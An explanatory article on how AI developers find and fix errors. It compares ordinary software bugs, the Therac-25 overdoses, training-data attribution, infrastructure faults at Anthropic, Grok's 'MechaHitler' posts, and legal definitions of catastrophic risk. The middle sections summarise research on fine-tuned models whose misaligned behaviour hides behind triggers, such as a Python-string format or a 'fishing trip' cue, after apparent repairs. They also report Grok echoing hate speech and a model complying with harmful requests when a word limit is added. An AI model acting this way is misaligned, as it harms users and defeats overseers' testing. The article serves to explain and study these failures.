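# How AI developers manage the risk of catastrophic errors

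## How ordinary software defects are managed

AI developers are companies and laboratories that build artificial intelligence systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their systems answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sometimes a system makes an error, doing something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Most of these errors waste a little of someone's time. A catastrophic error is one whose harm reaches a stated threshold of deaths, injuries or damage, which varies between organisations. Managing the risk means looking for such errors before release, estimating how likely they are, adding safeguards against them, deciding whether to release the system, and responding when something goes wrong. Deliberate use of a system to do harm is a separate problem.

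Nearly all of these steps have an older counterpart in ordinary software. Programmers have spent decades developing ways to find and fix mistakes in code, and the makers of medical devices and aircraft have added methods for code whose failure can kill people.

### Programs, trained models and deployed systems

A programmer writes an ordinary program as a list of instructions. If the program adds sales tax twice, a programmer can find the line that adds it the second time and change it. A trained model is also a program, but nobody writes its behaviour line by line. The developer sets up a large mathematical function containing millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and a training process adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, an article on the daily running of machine-learning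 systems, trace the difference to two facts. The first is that ordinary software is, at least ostensibly, deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, and machine-learning systems are not. The second is that data drives a model's behaviour as much as code does.

Users rarely meet a bare model. They meet a deployed system, which has several parts:

- the model itself;
- a fairly thin serving program, which loads the model into memory and carries requests and answers back and forth;
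- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words;
- filters that block some inputs or outputs;
- in an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, also tools such as a web browser or a file store, and permissions that limit what it can do with them.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Murphy and Underwood point out that a customer who queries "GPT-4o", an OpenAI model, at 16:18 and again at 18:16 has no guarantee of reaching the same system both times, because the provider may have shipped a new model, edited the prompt or added safety controls in between.

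The developer builds the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or a workplace. One company may do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's model is only a deployer. If the assistant malfunctions, either the bank or the model's developer may have caused the problem.

### Faults, failures, hazards and risk

A bug, or defect, is a mistake in a program's code, design or requirements that can make it behave wrongly. Reliability engineers call this mistake a fault, and it may sit in the code for years without effect. They use "error" narrowly, for the wrong internal state that arises when the faulty part runs, such as a wrong number in memory. A failure occurs when that wrong state affects the system's outward behaviour and the system stops doing its job. The distinction is useful because engineers can intervene at each point,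 by removing the fault, adding a check inside the program that catches the error, or fitting a separate device that keeps the failure from hurting anyone. In writing about AI, "error" usually has the broader meaning of behaviour by a deployed system that departs from what its developer, deployer and user intended.

A hazard is a condition or property that can lead to harm, such as a beam of radiation strong enough to kill. Severity is how bad the harm would be, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. A program with hundreds of trivial bugs may therefore carry less risk than a program with one serious bug.

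### The life of a bug

Suppose an all-night dental clinic takes bookings through a website. Before anyone writes code, the clinic and the programmers agree on requirements, including that a booking holds its slot until somebody cancels it. The programmers then write tests, which are small programs that make two bookings and check that both still stand. The tests pass, but on the last Sunday in October, when the clocks go back, a patient with a 1:30 a.m. appointment arrives to find that the booking is gone.

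The receptionist files a bug report saying what she did, what she expected and what happened. Someone on the software team grades its severity. A misspelt label can wait a month, while a lost appointment for a person in pain goes near the top of the list. An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure on demand, because otherwise it will be hard to show later that she has fixed it. She sets a test machine's clock to that night in October and makes two bookings, and the second erases the first. The cause is now easy to find. The program files bookings under local time, and 1:30 occurs twice on the night the clocks go back.

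Her patch stores bookings in universal time instead. She writes a regression test that replays the October night, then runs it with all the old tests, because a change in one place often breaks something in another. The team releases the new version to a handful of clinics first. In the usual form of such a staged release, as Murphy and Underwood describe it, a team exposes the new version to a small share of the traffic, watches it closely, and raises the share over time. If the first clinics then send their reminders an hour early, the team rolls back to the previous version, corrects the reminders and tries again. Afterwards it writes a post-mortem that records what happened and when, why no test covered the clock change, and who will do what about it.

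Developers of ordinary software accept that some defects will reach users, who report them so that the team can fix them quickly. This is reasonable when a failure means, for example, a missed dental appointment. It also depends on engineers being able to find the faulty line of code, which they mostly cannot do in a trained model.

### What safety-critical industries add

When a system's first failure may kill someone, engineers cannot wait for bug reports, so they begin with hazard analysis before writing any code. They start this early partly because the code is often not the source of the problem. Leveson and Turner (1993) observe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents have come from requirements that left something out or mishandled some condition, and relatively few from coding errors.

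Two forms of hazard analysis are common. In failure mode and effect analysis, the analyst works out how the failure of each component would affect the whole system. In fault-tree analysis, the analyst starts with a disaster, such as a radiation overdose, and works back through its possible causes, joining them with AND gates (all the causes must occur together) and OR gates (any one is enough). If two causes are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, an AND gate gives *p* × *q* and an OR gate gives *p* + *q* − *pq*. For example, if each cause has a probability of one in a thousand, the AND gate gives one in a million. These formulas apply only if the causes are independent, and the results are only as accurate as the probabilities used.

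These industries also demand stricter evidence for more dangerous functions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into classes that determine how much a manufacturer must show before selling one. Reviewers can also spend their time on the parts of a machine's code that could do the worst harm. The industries also want somebody other than the builder to check the work. Leveson and Turner cite a proposal by J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, for an independent panel to analyse every new type of radiation accelerator before hospitals use it. They also describe a US Air Force requirement that contractors for space systems submit a report listing the hazards, every safety-related failure during testing and what the contractor did about it, and keep the report up to date while the system is in service.

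Standards bodies have published general versions of this sequence. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers any risk an organisation faces and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51 covers only safety and defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out five stages that draw on both. Planning sets the scope, the goals (for example, that no single failure shall cause loss of life) and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them. Analysis estimates likelihood and consequences. Evaluation compares the result with the criteria, which some industries express as numerical limits. Reduction, which the paper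 calls mitigation, lowers the risk until it is acceptable. Buying insurance does not count as reduction in this sense, because it does not make the harm less likely.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state corporation, which installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the overdose or its complications.

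The machine had two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and greatly weakened the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In a third position, the turntable held only a mirror, which let the operator see with ordinary light where the beam would fall, and the beam was not supposed to come on. The hazard was that a beam of X-ray strength could come on when the turntable was not in the X-ray position.

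The older Therac-20 guarded against this with independent circuits and with mechanical interlocks, which keep a machine from operating unless certain conditions hold. On the Therac-25, AECL gave much of that work to the computer and decided against duplicating all the hardware safeguards. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from routines for earlier machines. When AECL drew up a fault tree in March 1983, it apparently left out software faults, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. The tree did give "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the figure in AECL's report. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed dose then in use.

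| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Told the physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Suspected a position switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Denied that the machine could have done it |
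| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Suggested an electrical problem |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Reproduced the fault with the hospital's help |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Found a second, different bug |

At Tyler in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and used the return key to move back down the screen. She did this quickly because she had done it many times. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

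Several tasks ran at once and shared the same memory. One of them read the operator's entry, set the beam accordingly and then set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits during that time, but a misplaced instruction cleared a flag after the first magnet, and the routine ignored any later change. Meanwhile another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam then had X-ray settings while the turntable was set for electrons, and the software appears to have had no check that compared the two. Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which task reaches the shared data first. In their terms, the misplaced instruction was the fault, the mismatch in memory was the error, and the beam that followed was the failure.

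The dose overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so the screen showed 6 units delivered out of 202. It also showed "Malfunction 54" and a "treatment pause", the milder of the machine's two kinds of stop. According to *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the case, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. Operators saw them often, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator pressed "P" to proceed, as usual. The video and audio links to the treatment room were not working, and the patient felt a second shock while getting up to look for help.

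AECL had tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine and very little in isolation. Its quality assurance manager claimed 2,700 hours of testing but, when users pressed him, explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That much use was unlikely to reveal a fault that occurred only when the operator made a particular edit within an eight-second window. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident, and two AECL engineers spent a day there afterwards without reproducing the malfunction. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace what she had typed. They found that the fault depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. The next day, AECL's engineer also failed to reproduce it until Hager told him to work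 faster.

By then AECL had already repaired the wrong part. After the Hamilton overdose, it suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. It could not reproduce the failure, but it redesigned the switch logic anyway and told hospitals that this had cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. Staff at Yakima had that figure when a patient developed striped burns a few months later, and it was one reason they ruled out the machine as the cause. Canada's radiation regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had both asked for a separate position sensor outside the computer's control, but AECL did not fit one. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment outright. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

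After Tyler, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch beneath it open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL's programmers fixed the Tyler fault by moving a misplaced instruction and adding a variable to record whether the operator was still editing. The Yakima accident of January 1987 was caused by a different fault in the code. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. The setup routine added one to this counter on every pass, and it made several hundred passes while it waited for the operator. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position. Leveson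 and Turner report that the fix was simply to give the counter a fixed value other than zero. AECL's quality assurance manager maintained that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would also have prevented this overdose, but nine months after Tyler the company had not yet installed them.

The FDA no longer trusted repairs of this kind. In an internal memo of February 1987, a staff member conceded that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and doubted that all the bugs were known. The FDA told AECL to advise hospitals against routine use of the machine and insisted on hardware safeguards. AECL added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable, and an interlock that acted on the turntable's position. The agency also had to press AECL to run a full round of tests after every later modification, which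 a careful software team does unprompted. One table in the test results appeared to show that the patch did not work, because a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

The Therac-20 had the same fault but also had protective circuits, so it shows how much the missing interlocks contributed to the accidents. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to practise on it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, traced the trips to odd editing sequences and then to the Tyler bug. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so on his machine the bug was only a nuisance. Accident investigations rarely offer a comparison this close to a controlled one, though Leveson and Turner warn against naming any single cause. The missing interlocks do not explain why the overdoses went on for nineteen months.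 AECL had no proper system for following up reports, the law did not yet require hospitals to file any, and Hager recalled AECL staff telling him after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overdose.

AECL finally commissioned a safety analysis that included the software, and an outside consultant inspected the functions tied to the worst hazards. The code for two of these functions, beam scanning and energy selection, was too tangled for the inspection to give much confidence, so AECL fitted interlocks that worked without the computer. Ed Miller, who had handled the case at the FDA, would not claim that anyone had found all the bugs, but he expected the new safety features to prevent a catastrophe when another bug appeared.

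## How errors in trained models differ from software bugs

AECL's programmers repaired the Tyler fault in the Therac-25 with a small change to the code. Most people expect any computer problem to be solved in a similar way, with someone finding the mistake and correcting it. The table breaks this expectation into five parts and compares them for the dental clinic's booking program and a large language model, the kind of trained model that produces ChatGPT's answers.

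| Expectation | Booking program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs are mistakes in the code | One line files bookings under local time | The code may be correct and the behaviour still wrong |
| Reading the code finds them | An engineer can find that line | Nobody can read the behaviour off the weights |
| A fixed bug stays fixed | Every later booking uses the corrected line | Retraining may change the answers to some prompts and not to others |
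| The same input gives the same result | The same two bookings always collide | The program chooses its words partly at random |
| Programmers can build to a specification | "A booking holds its slot until somebody cancels it" | Developers supply examples and scores that approximate what they want |

The middle column describes a single small, well-maintained program. Systems that run on many machines often don't meet that standard, so the contrast with trained models is less sharp than the table suggests.

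### Where the fault lies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights in many layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The same code does this whether the answer is right or wrong, polite or abusive. If an engineer swaps in the weights of another model with the same design, the behaviour changes even though the code stays the same.

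A fault in a model's behaviour usually comes from training, either from the examples or from the scores used to adjust the weights. Nobody can check all the examples. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training, contains about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to finish it.

Ordinary programs depend on data too. If a tax table contains a wrong rate, even flawless code will produce wrong bills. But an accountant can find and correct the rate, and only the bills that use it will change. A model has no single entry that sets, for example, how cautious it is about medicines. Training spreads the effect of each example over a vast number of weights, and the same weights contribute to many other behaviours.

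### Tracing an error to its cause

Developers can sometimes still trace an error to its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, which did not seem alarming. The word had become even more frequent by GPT-5.4, a few months later, and a second analysis linked it to the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality. Users who had chosen that personality received 2.5% of all responses, but those responses contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

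To teach the model this personality, OpenAI had used a reward, an automatic score that training is designed to increase. When the company compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward tended to score answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which some of the playful answers that earned high scores mentioned goblins, the company reused model-written answers as examples in later training, and the model then produced the word even more readily.

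The error was easier to find because it had a name that staff could search for, whereas an agent's poor judgement about when to delete a file leaves no similar term to search for.

Researchers have tried to make this kind of tracing systematic through training-data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would differ if a particular example had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without the example would show this directly, but doing so for millions of examples is impractical. Influence functions instead estimate the difference mathematically. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) point out in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that the calculation requires a lot of computation and assumes convexity, roughly that the training loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of large models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that one example's effect is spread so thinly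 across so many weights that it is hard to distinguish from noise.

Xiao and Aranguri instead used activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They drew on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Researchers in this field have found that many behaviours correspond to a particular pattern of increases and decreases in activations, called a direction. Adding this pattern to a model's activations can change the model's behaviour. Other researchers have extracted patterns for traits such as flattery and used them to predict how further training would shift a model's personality.

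The model they studied was OLMo 2, from the research institute AllenAI. Its last stage of training used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this stage, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added an innocent instruction such as "no more than 50 words", though it refused the same request without the addition. A person who makes such a request wants the answer, so the case borders on misuse, but the method would apply equally to an error. It has four steps:

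1. Take 150 prompts that show the behaviour. For each, feed the model's old and new answers to the earlier version of the model and subtract the average activations of the old answer from those of the new. The mean of these differences is a vector **v**, which represents the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair *d*, subtract the activations of the worse answer from those of the better one. This gives a vector **u**, the direction in which that pair pushed the model.
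3. Score the pair by the cosine of the angle between the two, **v**·**u** / (|**v**||**u**|). A score near 1 means that the pair pushed towards the bad behaviour, and a score near −1 that it pushed away.
4. Remove the highest-scoring pairs, or swap their labels, then retrain and measure again.

Removing 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the total, cut harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9% of responses. Swapping their labels instead cut harmful answers by 78%, to 1.7%. The search also uncovered a mistake that a person can understand. AllenAI had GPT-4o grade answers from 20 models, and in some pairs GPT-4o gave a higher grade to the answer that complied with a harmful request than to the one that refused.

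The retraining makes this better evidence than a plausible story about where the behaviour came from. This is also the closest case here to finding a faulty line of code, but the cause was spread across examples scattered among hundreds of thousands, and removing 30,000 pairs still left over a third of the problem. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing. Checking the result meant repeating the last stage of training each time, so the authors studied only one behaviour. They write that they chose the OLMo family because no other recent and competitive open models come with the training data, tools and intermediate versions that the method needs. Outsiders investigating a commercial model rarely have any of these.

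Knowing what caused a model's error does not determine how to fix it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of data attribution is explanation, and that the examples that have most influenced a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

### Why a repair may not hold

The patch to the clinic's booking software applies to every later booking. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee a fix in every case, because it adjusts the weights until the answers to a set of examples improve, and the answers to prompts unlike those examples may hardly change.

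A model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code may also start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that attempts to repair this behaviour can appear more successful than they are. They trained such models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, and the bad behaviour disappeared on the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. It came back when the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string (a piece of text inside a program), a format that resembled the insecure-code training.

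Mixing good examples with bad ones from the start hid the problem in a similar way. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time to plain questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding format. In another experiment, one training recipe in five was for a poisoned fish dish, and the rest were harmless. The resulting model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

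The team also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its own models. Developers add an instruction to training examples of bad behaviour, making the behaviour acceptable in that setting, so that the model does not learn it as a general habit. Models trained this way again showed no bad behaviour in the plain tests, but prompts worded like the instruction could trigger it, even when they meant the opposite.

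Dubiński and colleagues planted these faults and describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They found the repairs worthwhile, because bad answers became rarer even when the cues were present. But a developer who reran only the prompts behind the original complaints, as a regression test does, would have wrongly concluded that the fault was gone.

A fix can also come too late for the next model. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the reward that encouraged mentions of goblins, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, which should help later models. It then added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to limit GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins.

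Ordinary bugs return too, which is why programmers keep regression tests. But fixes accumulate in old code, an advantage that programmers discussed in the Hacker News thread *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025). An industrial controls engineer wrote that when a 30-year-old machine stops working, he looks for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because the code has not changed. Another contributor thought that language models had become ten times as reliable in two years. He gave no source, though few people would dispute that they have improved. Even so, average reliability can rise while a rare failure that could cause a catastrophe persists.

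### The same question twice

A language model usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model that usually answers a question correctly can sometimes get it wrong by chance. A tester can fix the random numbers or always take the most probable token, and in principle the model then gives the same answer every time. In practice, servers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these rounding differences can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

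Sensitivity to wording causes testers more trouble. If the booking program accepts an appointment for 2:00 on a Tuesday, it will almost certainly accept one for 2:15, because the same code handles both. OLMo 2 refused a harmful request but complied roughly 7% of the time when the user added a word limit. Testers would have to think of adding one, and a tester who did so and tried ten times would still have almost an even chance of seeing no failure.

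Large distributed systems are unpredictable too, and so was the Therac-25, which responded differently to the same keystrokes typed at different speeds. The variation in such systems comes from timing and load, which engineers can record and, with patience, recreate until they find the cause. Engineers can sometimes reproduce a model's bad answer exactly, but that alone doesn't show why the model gave it.

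One contributor to *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* remarked that the same doubts apply to hiring people, since no employer can read a recruit's thoughts or rule out mistakes. This is a fair point, and employers respond by supervising recruits and limiting their authority, as developers can with models. But models differ from employees in two ways. A junior programmer usually becomes more reliable over the course of a project, as another contributor noted, whereas a model's weights do not change as it works. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weakness.

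### Building to a specification

A programmer can write code from the clinic's requirement about bookings, and a tester can check the code against it. AI developers can write down requirements too, but training uses examples and scores. OpenAI wanted a playful manner, and the score it used inadvertently rewarded mentions of goblins. A system prompt looks more like a specification because it consists of plain instructions, but no code enforces them, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them.

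Missing or mistaken requirements also cause many accidents with ordinary software, but they are easier to fix there once somebody notices them. When AECL finally accepted that the beam must never come on with the turntable in the wrong position, engineers could build an interlock. The requirement "Never give dangerous medical advice" is just as clear to a human reader, but nobody knows how to train a model that is certain to comply. Developers can still meet strict requirements in the code around the model, for example by denying an agent access to a bank account so that it cannot empty it.

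Another objection in the Hacker News thread was that these differences matter for unsupervised decisions, such as controlling traffic lights, but much less for coding agents, whose work a programmer should supervise. This is right as long as the programmer actually checks the work.

### Running a model as a service

The tools that keep ordinary software running were designed for programs with predictable answers. In their article, Murphy and Underwood examine these tools individually and find that most work poorly for trained models. They argue mainly from experience and offer few measurements. Underwood led reliability at Anthropic when the article appeared.

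In a health check, a monitoring program sends an ordinary service a simple request every few seconds and compares the reply with the expected one. A language model can reply promptly and fluently and still be wrong, but comparing its answers with stored ones causes false alarms. For example, if the stored answer to how many legs humans have is "two", the check reports a deviation when an improved model answers that most have two but some have one or none. At a conference in 2025, Brendan Burns of Microsoft audibly surprised the audience by saying that his company validated new models in part of its Azure cloud service by having other language models judge the output and by counting how many employees pressed the equivalent of a thumbs-up button.

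Automatic alerts need a number that stays fairly stable until something goes wrong. Even response time is unsuitable, because a model may take seconds on one request and many minutes on another. Checking whether each answer is correct would take about as much computing as producing it. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine-learning practitioners who responded did not monitor how their models performed in use. They contrast this with ordinary software, where leaving an application unmonitored would be professional negligence.

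Gradual rollout is also less informative for trained models than for ordinary software. The team needs to watch the new version for a long time, during which what users ask may change. Other models in the same product can affect the results, so there may be no stable version to compare with. User approval can also mislead, as it did before OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter people.

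A version label for ordinary software identifies an exact set of files. Programmers also number versions by a convention that lets users tell a small repair from a major change. A complete label for a deployed model would have to cover the training data, each later stage of training, the weights, the filters and the system prompt. Most organisations do not track all this carefully, according to Murphy and Underwood. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell which version of the system gave a bad answer.

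The quick patch is the part of software maintenance that is hardest to reproduce with a trained model. Rebuilding the small program that runs the model seldom fixes the error. Training a new model can cost millions of dollars and take several months. Changing the system prompt or redoing some of the fine-tuning costs much less, but making the change and testing it systematically may still take days or weeks. A team that needs to act within hours can restore an earlier version, block certain outputs, edit the prompt without full testing, or switch the system off.

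### Three bugs at Anthropic

Some errors in AI systems come from the software and servers that run the model, rather than from the model itself. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three such faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
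| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and obvious mistakes into code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | Sometimes discarded the most probable token | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September, then a different calculation |

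The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how requests were divided among servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users far more than others.

The compiler bug was harder to find. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its program for one type of chip occasionally dropped the most probable token. Two parts of the calculation were rounding differently and could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For some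 combinations of settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. This second bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

Engineers dealt with all of this through ordinary debugging, without retraining a model. They isolated the shortcut's fault in a small program that reproduced it, rolled back the changes and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there too as a precaution. The case also shows that ordinary software can be difficult to fix, since the code was hard to diagnose and one correct repair exposed another fault.

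The faults were hard to detect. The first complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the matter as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault appeared. Anthropic had run its usual evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but the evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a fault removes the best next word, the model picks another, and the text that follows often still makes sense. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters and developed more sensitive evaluations, and it said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that customers use.

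### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the code that prepares the bot's input, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, began adding outdated instructions. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., according to the full statement, reproduced on the Dutch web page *groks instructies*.

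xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters. They pointed to three lines. One told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, the bot consequently put engagement ahead of its other instructions and echoed whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the outdated instructions and replayed the threads that had set off the offensive replies.

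xAI used ordinary debugging to find the bad update, remove it and replay the failures. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. A programmer can usually tell what a misplaced instruction will do by reading it, but xAI had to experiment to learn what these lines did. The experiments identified the lines that mattered but did not show how the model would respond to the next badly chosen sentence. xAI said it normally tests the bot together with its instructions before a release, but did not explain why those tests had not stopped the update.

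The cause is also in some doubt. The fact-checking site PolitiFact describes an earlier change, over the 4 July weekend, when xAI's published instructions told the bot to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that xAI removed similar permissions from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts. The company's explanation may be correct but incomplete, and outsiders cannot tell how much each set of instructions contributed.

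On 9 July xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, and the name "MechaHitler" soon reappeared for a different reason. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked what it thought, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. It had no instruction to do this, The Decoder reports, and its system prompt asked for sources from all sides on controversial topics. This time xAI had no outdated lines to delete. It adjusted the prompts and said it would keep watching for further problems.

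## When an AI error counts as catastrophic

Grok's antisemitic posts offended many people, but nobody died, and the posts would not count as a catastrophe under any law or company policy that defines one by a number of deaths or a sum of money. In California, the legal definition determines which dangers a large AI developer must assess and describe publicly. OpenAI uses its own definition to choose which abilities to measure before a release. Developers may also look for errors that fall outside these definitions, but they have less reason to.

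### Four definitions

The table compares definitions from a California law on the largest AI models, the European Union's AI Act, an OpenAI safety policy, and US design rules for airliners.

| Definition | People | Money | One event? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | Harm without certain listed conduct |
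| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | No | Risks not specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Anything smaller |
| Airliners, "catastrophic failure condition" | Multiple deaths | None | Yes | Financial loss, and injuries without deaths |

The California law is Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will "materially contribute" to harm on the scale in the table. The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

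- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature's findings at the start of the law mention catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". The list of three things covers malicious uses much better than malfunctions, because a system can make a deadly mistake without doing any of them.

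Lawmakers have also lowered the threshold. An earlier version of the California bill set it at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis, and New York's RAISE Act also started at 100. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that amendments signed in March 2026 replaced New York's definition with California's from January 2027. An accident that killed 70 people could therefore count as catastrophic under the final texts, though it would have fallen below the threshold in the early ones.

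The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no numerical threshold, so developers have to judge how much harm is enough. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the AI Act, describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model. The EU's Code of Practice gives some guidance. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess weapons threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful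 manipulation, and should look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. An everyday medical mistake would have to qualify as one of these other risks.

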